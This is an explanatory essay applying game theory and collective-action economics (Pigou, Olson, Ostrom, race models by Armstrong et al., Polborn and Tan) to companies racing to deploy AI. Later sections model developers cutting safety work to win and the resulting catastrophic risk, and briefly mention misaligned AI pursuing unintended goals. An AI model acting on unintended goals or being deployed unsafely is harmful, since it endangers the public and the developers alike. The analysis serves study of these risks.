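# Why companies may deploy AI against their own long-run interests

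## How a rational company can act against its own interests

Artificial intelligence can earn a company money while damaging the conditions it depends on. A developer that shortens its safety testing reaches customers before its rivals, but it also raises the chance of an accident that turns the public against every developer. An employer that replaces staff with software saves their wages, but those workers spent some of that money on its own industry's products. If the later losses outweigh the earlier gains, the company has acted against its long-run interest, which is what it would choose after counting all later effects on itself, including the effects of rivals acting the same way.

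Some companies harm themselves because their managers misjudge a risk. It is harder to explain why a company would do so when its managers and shareholders both foresee the loss. The shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive, so they could order the company to stop. One reason they may not is that different shareholders have quite different stakes. The other is that one company's restraint may do little to prevent the harm, since its rivals carry on.

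### Whose interests

At least four parties have an interest in what a company does. The firm itself, as a continuing business, has an interest in its profits over its whole life. Its managers care about their pay and position, mostly over the years they expect to stay. Its owners care about the value of their shares in that one firm, which they can sell, and limited liability caps their loss at what they paid. The fourth party is owners as a class, meaning the shareholders of all companies taken together. The nearest real equivalent is a fund that holds shares in almost every listed company.

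These interests often coincide, but *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) describes a case in which they do not. Suppose BlackRock, an asset manager whose funds own shares across the economy, forced the oil companies Exxon and Chevron each to cut emissions by 40%, and each company's share price fell by 20% as a result. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on the two holdings. To estimate what it would gain, Condon ran a standard climate-economy model twice, the second time removing 1% of industrial emissions each year through 2100, and discounted the difference in damage at 7%. By that estimate, BlackRock's portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of damage, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

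Carrying on as before is therefore good for Exxon as a firm, for an executive who holds much of her wealth in Exxon shares, and for a shareholder who owns little else. It is bad for owners as a class. Condon calls the calculation an oversimplification, and it leaves out how the supply of and demand for oil would respond, so readers should not rely much on the $3.4 billion figure. But the firm's interests still conflict with the diversified owner's as long as the damage to the owner's other holdings exceeds the gain on the two oil companies.

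### Why the owners may not stop it

Company law does not oblige directors to close this gap. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a Meta shareholder argued that sensible investors diversify, so their returns follow the economy as a whole, and Meta's directors therefore had a duty not to raise Meta's profits at the economy's expense. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one firm.

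Directors may still consider the interests of others. Laster added that a company which becomes a pariah by harming the wider economy will not create durable value for its shareholders, and that directors can and should take this into account. Founders can also write a different duty into the company's charter. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) treats it as equally settled that a board may weigh the interests of diversified investors, though the board can also decline to do so.

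Diversified owners also don't always have enough votes to control a company. According to the complaint in the Meta case, institutions held 75% of the publicly traded shares, yet Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company with 13.6% of the equity because shares of his class carry ten votes each. The complaint also alleged that Meta tied executive pay solely to its own financial performance.

Even where large funds have influence, they may have less reason to use it than Condon's figures suggest. Tallarita (2021), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, argues that index funds do not own the whole economy. One of the broadest American funds holds so little in Africa, India, China and the Middle East that it would bear only part of the world's climate damage. A fund manager also runs many funds, and a measure that helps investors in its global fund may hurt investors in its energy fund, to whom it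 owes the same duties. And most of the world's firms are privately held, belong to states, or have a controlling or influential shareholder. Tallarita was writing about climate change, but the last two obstacles would apply to almost any harm that one industry inflicts on the rest of the economy.

The interests of owners as a class can also differ from the public's. Laster cites the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock on competing companies that lower output and raise prices. An investor with shares in all of them may gain, while society as a whole loses.

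### Externalities and the arithmetic of the trap

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action causes for someone other than the person or company taking it. Laster gives the example of a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a costlier, cleaner one. If it picks the cheap process, its owners receive all of the extra profit but feel only a small part of the pollution, which spreads across the surrounding community. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou distinguished the private return on an investment, which the investor receives, from the social return, which counts the effects on everybody. He wrote that industrialists are generally interested only in the private return.

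The remedy named after Pigou, the Pigouvian tax, is a charge on an action equal to the cost the action imposes on others. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* gives the example of a paper mill that pays a tax for its pollution and so has to count the damage among its own costs. Conversable Economist's *pigouvian taxes and bounties* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Pigou pairs such taxes with "bounties", or subsidies for actions that benefit others.

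The factory mostly harms its neighbors. A company can end up worse off when its actions harm other firms in its industry and those firms harm it in the same way.

Take a group of n equal firms. An action earns 1 for the firm that takes it and costs the group C in total, shared evenly, so that every firm, including the one that acts, bears C/n. The firm gains by acting if 1 > C/n. The group loses if C > 1. Both conditions hold in the range

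1 < C < n

and within that range each firm has reason to do what leaves all of them worse off.

With five firms, the trap arises when C, the total cost of one firm's action, is between 1 and 5. Suppose C is 3, so that each firm bears 0.6. A firm that acts gains 1 and comes out 0.4 ahead, while the other four lose 2.4 between them. Each firm has the same incentive to act, but if all five do, each gains 1, bears 3 in costs, and finishes at −2. If none had acted, each would have finished at 0. No firm can fix this alone, because one that holds back while the other four act gains nothing, still bears 2.4 of their costs, and finishes at −2.4.

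The conflict disappears outside this range. If C is 0.8, all the firms are better off acting. If C is 6, each firm's share of the damage is 1.2, which is more than it earns, so it holds back on its own.

With one firm the range is empty, because no number lies between 1 and 1. A sole producer bears the whole cost and acts only when C is below 1, which is also when acting is worthwhile for the group. An investor with equal stakes in all five firms is in much the same position, which is why she may want something that none of the five boards would choose. (Adding firms widens the trap, since each then bears a smaller share of the harm it does.)

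A Pigouvian tax would align each firm's incentives with the group's without any change of ownership. At C = 3, each action imposes 2.4 on the other four firms, so the tax is 2.4. The firm now earns 1, bears 0.6, pays 2.4, and ends at −2, so it holds back. At C = 0.8, the tax would be only 0.64, and the firm would go ahead with a gain of 0.2, which is also the group's net gain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the same structure as a public goods game. Each player can keep an endowment or contribute it, and the contributions are multiplied and then shared equally among all players. Holding back corresponds to contributing, since the firm gives up 1 and spares the group C. A player's net gain from keeping the endowment is the same however many others contribute. With five firms, that gain is 0.4 whether none or all of the others hold back.

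The rule makes the strong simplifying assumptions that the firms are equal, that they share the harm evenly, and that each action adds the same amount of harm. When shares differ, each firm's decision depends on whether its own share of the cost exceeds its gain. A firm that would bear most of the damage may then hold back while smaller rivals go ahead.

### Worse off than what

In the example, the five firms finish at −2 rather than the 0 they would have reached through joint restraint. The example doesn't show whether they would have been better off if the technology had never existed.

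Suppose the technology also brings each firm a benefit of 5, whether or not anyone takes the harmful action. Each firm then has 5 under joint restraint, 3 if they all act, and 0 without the technology. If they all act, the firms are worse off than under joint restraint but much better off than without the technology. If the benefit is 1 instead of 5, each firm ends at −1 when they all act, which is worse than both the 1 it would have under joint restraint and the 0 it would have without the technology.

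The claim that firms are worse off than under joint restraint is weaker than the claim that they are worse off than if none of them used the technology. Firms that could coordinate perfectly could choose not to use the technology, so their best joint plan is at least as good for them as abstaining. Evidence that an industry would have done better without a technology therefore also shows that it has done worse than under its best joint plan. The reverse does not follow, and an argument from competition alone establishes only the weaker claim.

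Companies can jointly limit how much AI they deploy without giving it up entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about herdsmen who share a pasture. They may all prefer an empty pasture to a ruined one, but their total income is highest when some cattle graze there.

### Two games that look alike

With two firms, a small table can show every outcome. In this example, the action earns 4 for the firm that takes it and costs each firm 3, including the one that acts. The total cost of 6 is 1.5 times the gain, which is inside the range for n = 2. Each cell lists firm A's result first, then firm B's.

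| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A goes ahead | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets −2 by going ahead and −3 by holding back. Going ahead is A's dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other player does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go ahead and get −2, when both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the players' dominant strategies lead to a result they all like less than joint restraint. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, so neither has to be suspicious of the other.

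For this reason, talk cannot solve a single play of the game. Even if the two chief executives meet beforehand and promise to hold back, A does better by going ahead, whether or not it believes B's promise. A contract with an enforceable penalty larger than 1 would work by changing the numbers in the table.

One cell in the table changes if customers will pay a premium, worth 2 to each firm, only when both firms have tested the product properly.

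| Assurance game | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | −3, 1 |
| A goes ahead | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

A's best choice now depends on B. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too (2 against 1), and if B goes ahead, A prefers to go ahead (−2 against −3). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to hold back if the others do and to go ahead if they don't. It is stable for both firms to hold back and also for both to go ahead, so they can get stuck going ahead even though both would prefer that they all held back.

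A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. With other payoffs, A would need more confidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's stag hunt example, a hunter always gets 3 by hunting hare alone. If he hunts stag, he gets 4 if his partner does too and nothing otherwise, so he needs to be more than 75% sure that his partner will join him.

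Communication can supply some of that confidence, but how much is disputed. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in some assurance games an agreement to cooperate conveys no information, a claim that *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tests. The table above shows such a game. Even if A intends to go ahead, it would rather have B hold back (1 instead of −2), so it has reason to make the same promise as an honest firm.

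The experimental evidence gives Aumann some support. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found that players who could not communicate settled on the worse outcome, and that non-binding messages moved them toward the better one. But agreements were fragile when players had a strict preference about what their opponent did. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with letting a player see the other's previous move, and found that seeing the move was more effective in games whose structure gives players no reason to believe the messages. For companies in an assurance game, a promise of restraint is likely to be more effective if rivals can check it.

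Five mechanisms could lead AI companies into positions of this kind:

- Developers cut back on safety work to keep up with one another, and so raise the risk of a disaster that hurts them all.
- Employers replace workers with AI and, in doing so, reduce the income that customers have to spend.
- Companies build more capacity than the industry can use at a profit, because each hopes to win the business for itself.
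- Companies use up something that the whole industry depends on, such as public trust.
- Managers or owners keep most of the gain from a risky decision while other people bear much of the loss.

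## What collective-action theory predicts for a group of firms

The arithmetic of the trap assumes a fixed number of firms, each deciding once and on its own. In real industries, new firms enter, and the same rivals compete year after year and sometimes agree on rules. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have worked out how each of these facts changes the result, largely by studying fisheries, pastures, lobbies and cartels.

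### Resources that anyone can use

A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground or an oil field under several owners' land, is one that many users can draw on, where whatever one takes leaves less for the others. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, which is the income left after all the costs of fishing, including wages and a normal return on the boat. A rich fishing ground could produce plenty of rent, but if anyone may fish there, any surplus attracts another boat.

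In a simple example, each boat costs 4 a season to run, and its catch is worth 20 minus the number of boats. With N boats, the fleet's total surplus is N(16 − N), which is largest, at 64, with eight boats. A ninth boat would earn its owner 7 but reduce the earnings of the other eight by 1 each, so the total would fall to 63. The owner still gains by adding it, and others do the same until there are 16 boats. Each boat's catch is then worth only the 4 it costs to run, which leaves the fleet with no surplus.

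The first eight owners could agree to fish less, but that would only make the ground more attractive to newcomers. With 16 boats, the owners are worse off than under their best joint plan, but no worse off than if the fishing ground had never existed. As long as owners can leave without loss, open entry eliminates an industry's gains but does not cause it a net loss.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the problem famous with the example of herdsmen who each keep adding animals to a shared pasture. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin wrote (quoted in Athenarium's *Prisoners in perpetuity?*). His remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", meaning rules with penalties that people accept because the rules bind everyone else too.

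Economists tend to rate Hardin's essay below Gordon's article. In *Trade, tragedy, and the commons*, Copeland and Taylor credit Gordon with the full analysis and Hardin with popularizing the phrase "tragedy of the commons". Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay conceptually flawed and contrasts its emphasis on coercive policies with the earlier literature on property rights.

### Group size and the firm that acts alone

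Hardin's remedy requires somebody to organize the agreement, which takes time and money. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained why each firm would rather leave the job to others. All the firms in a competitive industry want a higher price, yet each gains by selling more, and their combined output pushes the price down. A firm that foresees this and cuts its own output does even worse, since the price falls anyway and it has less to sell. Lobbying for a tariff presents the same difficulty, because every producer benefits from the tariff, including those that didn't help pay for the campaign. Economists call it free riding when someone benefits from the effort or restraint of others without contributing.

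Small groups can escape if one member gains enough to act alone. Imagine that five firms could build a shared system for reporting accidents, which would cost 10 and be worth 30 to the industry. If the firms are equal, each would get a benefit of 6, and none will pay 10. If one firm has 40% of the market and benefits in proportion, the system is worth 12 to it, and it will build the system even if the other four pay nothing. Olson called such a group "privileged". His condition is that some member's share of the benefit, F, times the benefit to the whole group, V, exceeds the total cost C:

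F × V > C

Even then, the group gets less than it should. The large firm receives only 40 cents of each dollar of benefit, so it stops spending once another dollar would bring the industry less than $2.50. It passes up spending that would bring the industry between $1 and $2.50 per dollar. The smaller firms benefit from what the large one pays for, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

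He applied the same reasoning to output. If a 1% cut in an industry's output raises the price by 4%, and production costs are negligible, a firm with a quarter of the sales has reason to stop expanding. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, a 1% cut would have to raise the price by 1,000% for any of them to have the same reason.

Olson divided groups in which no member gains enough to act alone into two kinds. In an "intermediate" group, members notice whether the others contribute. If one firm stops, the burden on the rest visibly rises and they may stop too, and fear of that may keep the firm contributing. Olson thought theory could not determine what such a group would do. A "latent" group has too many members for anyone to notice if one stops contributing. He expected these groups to do nothing for their common interest without a selective incentive, which is a reward or penalty that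 depends on whether the individual member contributes. The state's penalty for not paying taxes is an example.

Whether a group of companies can cooperate also depends on what it is trying to obtain. A producer that benefits from a tariff without lobbying for it doesn't reduce the benefit to those that lobbied. But customers buy a limited amount at a higher price, so a firm that stays out of a price agreement can expand until it has taken all the sales the others gave up. An agreement to restrict output may therefore need every firm to join, which lets each hold out for better terms. Olson allowed that a holdout does less damage if its costs rise steeply as it expands. The same companies may thus lobby together successfully but fail to restrain themselves in the market. If AI developers agreed to delay a product, a holdout could take their customers, as in the price agreement. Jointly funding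 safety research is more like lobbying for a tariff.

The evidence on Olson's theory is mixed. He cited figures showing that 153 of 421 American trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members, which fits his view that small groups organize more easily. But a count of existing associations cannot show how many small industries failed to form one. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2005) describes the theory as having poor empirical support when applied to business political activity, where it should work best.

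### Users who made their own rules

Hardin's herdsmen never talk to one another or make rules. In *The Drama of the Commons*, Dietz and Ostrom (2002) point out that his analysis and others like it assume that people act only from self-interest, and that communication, trust and binding agreements are missing or ineffective. Those assumptions fit some situations, but in others people have made agreements that prevented the tragedy.

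The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who share natural resources. Her book *Governing the commons* (1990) describes communities that managed such resources with reasonable success over long periods, through institutions that resembled neither a state nor a market. She objected to Hardin's treating the users as trapped. The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma cannot talk because the police keep them apart, but fishers who share a bay can meet and change their rules. Researchers have to find out whether a particular group is able to do this. Ostrom also warned that a central agency without reliable information may set the limit or the fine wrongly, or punish herders who are cooperating.

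The specific rules varied widely from place to place, but the lasting arrangements tended to share eight features, which she called design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and users bear costs in proportion to their benefits.
- Most users have a say in changing the rules.
- Monitors who are users, or who answer to them, watch both the users and the resource.
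- Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognizes their right to make rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has several layers.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies that assessed these principles and found that two-thirds of the studies supported them. Not every group governs itself, though. Edella Schlager, a colleague of Ostrom's, compared 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had rules about who could fish where and how, while 11 had no organization.

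Ostrom also tested the theory in the laboratory with Roy Gardner and James Walker. Eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose return depended on what everyone did. The group would have earned far more by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource than by putting in 64, as standard theory predicts self-interested players will do. Without communication, they put in even more than 64. When players could talk, they overused the resource less and earned more, although they could not make binding promises. So talk can help even where standard theory predicts no effect, at least in a fixed group of people who make decisions together repeatedly.

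Companies only partly resemble these groups. An industry open to newcomers lacks the first of the eight features, and competition law may deny rivals the right to make rules together.

### How long cheating stays hidden

Monitoring and penalties deter a firm only if it cares about what happens after its rivals catch it. Game theorists express this as a condition on a game that the same players repeat. In each period, a firm earns T if it cheats while the others hold back, R if all hold back, and P if all race, with T > R > P. The others discover the cheating after L periods and then race forever. Each firm weights the next period's profit by δ, so if δ is 0.9, a dollar of profit next period is worth 90 cents today.

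A firm that holds back gets R in every period. A firm that cheats gets T for the first L periods, which carry a fraction 1 − δ^L of the total weight, and P from then on. It therefore has reason to hold back if

R ≥ (1 − δ^L)T + δ^L P

which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If rivals discover cheating after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If they take four periods, δ must be at least about 0.84. A larger payoff from cheating raises the requirement further, as the last column shows.

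| Periods before discovery | δ needed if T = 5 | δ needed if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

An established company could easily meet some of these values. If it discounts future profits at 10% a year, its yearly δ is 0.91, and with T = 5 it would hold back even if cheating stayed hidden for seven years. But δ also includes the chance that the game continues. If there is a 40% chance each year that a new technology ends the game, δ falls to about 0.55. The company would then hold back if discovery took one year but not if it took two. And if hidden progress could give a cheater a permanent lead, the others might be unable to reduce its profits to P, so their threat to do so would no longer deter cheating.

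Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, as in the assurance game. In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) notes that such results require patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe. If the firms know which period is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it, which removes the reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the first.

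The threat to race forever is also crude, since it hurts the firms that carry it out. Ostrom and her colleagues found no case of users punishing a violation this way in the field studies they analyzed.

A larger group needs only a little more patience. In the earlier example of five firms, where an action earns 1 for the firm and costs the group 3 in total, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.17. With a thousand firms and the same total cost, it rises only to 0.33. But one cheater among a thousand costs each of the others just 0.003. They probably wouldn't notice, and all 999 would be unlikely to abandon restraint over so small a loss. The formula assumes that they would, and this assumption fails in Olson's latent groups.

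### Competition as compulsion

A firm that holds back alone earns less. Karl Marx went further, arguing that competition is an outside force that leaves each capitalist no real choice, whatever he wants. One of his examples was the length of the working day, which Britain's Factory Acts eventually limited.

Ganz (2026) applies the argument to AI in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*. In his account, fear of falling behind drives firms to replace the workers who buy their products. Even a benevolent employer may dismiss some workers, reasoning that all would lose their jobs if the firm failed. Ganz acknowledges that this resembles John Maynard Keynes's worry about falling demand more than Marx's theory, which also involves labor, value and profitability. He adds that the economist James Crotty extended the idea of coercion to investment.

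Marx and Olson agree that firms pursuing their own profit can damage an interest they all share. Marx still expected capitalists and workers to organize and act as classes. Olson replied that a capitalist benefits from a pro-business government whether or not he helped bring it to power, so a rational capitalist tends to his own business instead of working for his class. He argued that the absence of the class struggle Marx predicted could just as well be a result of self-interest, whereas critics had taken it as a sign that people are less self-interested than Marx thought.

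Marx's version also makes restraint harder to sustain over time, because patience does not help a firm that would go bankrupt before anyone discovered its rival's cheating. But how many firms are in that position is a factual question. A business with thin margins and heavy debts may be, while a company with large profits or patient investors can afford to lose some sales. If such a company says that competition left it no choice, it may mean only that restraint would have cost it money.

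Writers have long disagreed about how easily capitalists can organize. Bowman, in *Achieving Capitalist Solidarity*, notes that Adam Smith and Friedrich Engels both thought capitalists faced no serious obstacle because they were few, and that even Olson rated their chances as relatively good. Bowman's own work, including the 1982 article *The Logic of Capitalist Collective Action*, starts from the difficulty of organizing. In *Capitalist Collective Action*, Bowman (1989) examines when firms that do not want to compete with one another, but often cannot avoid it, manage to organize their competition. His case is the American coal industry before the Second World War.

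Bowman agrees with Olson that firms do not automatically act together on a common interest, but gives more weight to the competition between them. Olson's contrast between a tariff and a price agreement implies that firms find it easier to lobby together than to stop undercutting one another. If so, the two positions are easier to reconcile.

Ganz considers a tax on automation too mild and prefers some social coordination of investment. But a large enough tax could change the behavior even of firms under the competitive compulsion Marx describes. If competitors had to pay the tax too, a firm could hold back from automating without giving them a cost advantage.

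### Five conditions for restraint

The theories point to five conditions that make it easier for firms to hold back.

| Condition | Restraint is more likely if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | There are few, or one is very large | Each bears more of the harm it causes |
| Visibility of cheating | Rivals discover it quickly | The cheater has less time to profit |
| Patience | Firms care about later profits and expect to be there to earn them | They have more to lose from a future race |
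| Entry of newcomers | New firms cannot easily join | Outsiders cannot take the business that the others give up |
| An enforcer | Someone can penalize the cheater alone | The others need not race in order to punish it |

Only a handful of frontier AI companies train models at or near the highest current capability, so each bears a sizable share of any harm to the industry and would quickly notice a rival's public launch. It is harder for them to see what a rival is training in its own data centers, and a company that expects one winner to take a lasting lead has less reason to protect later profits. The cost of training keeps many newcomers out, though Dasdan counts low entry barriers among the reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were. The companies also operate in several countries, and no single authority can penalize them all. Frontier companies therefore most resemble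 Olson's intermediate group, which may or may not hold back. The many thousands of firms that use AI are a latent group. A retailer would hardly notice if a company elsewhere in the economy replaced ten clerks with software, and could not punish it. New firms can also use the software from their first day. Even with patient managers, these firms have little reason to hold back for one another's sake unless a law, a tax or some other selective incentive applies to each of them.

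## Why a disaster that would ruin every firm may not stop a race

A race to build a decisive new technology may happen only once, so companies would have no later chance to punish a rival for cheating. Shared danger might restrain them instead, since a firm that would be ruined along with its rivals has its own reason to be careful. Economists and philosophers have built simple models to study how much restraint to expect from this shared danger.

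### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

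A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds instead, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by 1/μ per unit given up, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

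s × e/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(e × n)

with complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team then expects 0.25, half of what it would expect if both chose complete safety.

When μ is higher, skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less, so the risk falls. The next table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated with the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

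| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More enmity, more teams, and more information about capabilities all raise the risk here. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, and it has to cut more when the runner-up is closer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports somewhat similar behaviour in a laboratory race, where participants who lagged were more inclined to choose unsafe development. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues revisited how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities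 affects investment in safety.

### Whether more competitors add to the danger

Later models differ on how the number of teams affects the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed.

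Polborn (2025) found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that two competitors can be the worst case. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted version sets the risk for everyone. A player that is more careful than the rest lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the players settle at the same level. The safest level they can settle at depends only on the player that values winning most. The gain from getting slightly ahead of N − 1 equal rivals is largest with two players, because it is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two and 0.16 for five.

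Polborn and Armstrong et al. reach different results because they make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong et al.'s *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. As more teams join, each is less likely to win and so has less to fear from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player endangers everybody whether or not it wins. As rivals join, the danger from its recklessness hardly changes, but it has less to gain by being reckless. Which model suits AI depends on whether a losing company could also cause the disaster, for example through an accident during training.

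### A race for a prize of 100

In a simple example, two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both are careful, the risk of disaster is 5% and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. If only one hurries, the risk is 15%, and the hurrying firm wins 80% of the time when there is no disaster. It expects 0.85 × 80 = 68, and the careful firm expects 0.85 × 20 = 17. If both hurry, the risk is 25% and each expects 0.75 × 50 = 37.5.

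| Lower risk | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 47.5, 47.5 | 17, 68 |
| A hurries | 68, 17 | 37.5, 37.5 |

Each firm does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm ends up 10 worse off than if both had held back, but still 37.5 better off than if nobody had invented the technology.

Now suppose that haste is more dangerous, with a 50% risk if one firm hurries and 60% if both do.

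| Higher risk | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 47.5, 47.5 | 10, 40 |
| A hurries | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

A firm now does better by being careful if its rival is careful (47.5 against 40), but still does better by hurrying if its rival hurries (20 against 10), so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. The change happens once the risk of disaster from a single hurrying firm passes about 41%, because an 80% chance of the prize, reduced by that risk, is then worth less than 47.5. With the payoffs in the second table, a firm has the higher expected payoff from being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to be careful.

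Greater danger can therefore make restraint possible where it wasn't before, but only if it threatens the firms and their owners. If the extra risk fell on bystanders and left the prize intact, the numbers in the first table would not change.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar switch in a model of two firms that keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, expressed a similar preference at Davos in January 2026, when both said they would favor a pause if every competitor joined it.

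### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Two players are each able to deploy an AI worth V, at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The player that doesn't deploy gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are

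deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because the disaster hits the player that waited as hard as the one that moved. It therefore cancels out when a player compares them, and deploying first is better whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I

If V = 100, I = 10, S = 0, the risk of disaster is 20%, and D = 500, deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and waiting is worth −100, so the player deploys. If D is 1,000, deploying is worth −130 and waiting −200, so deploying is still better by 70. Tan calls the values of V at which a player deploys despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 137.5 when D is 500 and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000, so a bigger disaster enlarges the region without deterring anyone from deploying.

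Both players would have had 0 if neither had deployed, so they end up worse off than if the technology had never existed. That is not true of the firms racing for the prize of 100. The boat owners in Gordon's fishery could leave without loss, but a firm that leaves an AI race can still be harmed by a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once an industry has more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026): a catastrophe affects firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well take part and hope to win.

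The loss from a disaster cancels out in Tan's comparison because a player that waits expects its rival to deploy at the same moment and with the same risk, so the player can't change the chance of disaster. In the first prize table, however, a firm that hurries adds 10 percentage points to the risk whatever its rival does. If a disaster in that example made each firm lose more than 205 on top of the prize, neither would hurry.

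Tan's own assumptions also suggest that waiting can lower the risk. The chance that the AI is safe rises with the time, t, spent on safety research, as 1 − exp(−λt). With λ = 0.5 a year, the risk of disaster is 37% after two years and 22% after three. If one player could deploy after two years and its rival after three, going first would be worth about 53 more than waiting, ignoring the disaster. But going first also raises the risk by 14 percentage points, so if the player's loss from a disaster, D, is more than about 370, it does better to wait and let the rival take the whole prize.

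The size of the disaster is thus irrelevant only when the rivals are level. Tan accepts that a leader could put safety first if it had proof that its rival was far behind, but expects a sprint once the rival gets close. Tan also reports that *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players have yet to choose whether to race, whereas Tan assumes the race has already begun. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise concludes that adding shared existential risk to a race between states could create conditions for cooperation.

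The outcome also depends on who the players are. At a 20% risk, the player that deploys first expects a loss only if D exceeds 350, three and a half times the prize. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so a start-up with little besides its AI is unlikely to have that much to lose. A large company with other profitable businesses might, and so might executives who count their own lives among their possible losses, or the governments that Tan mainly has in mind.

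### "If we don't, someone else will"

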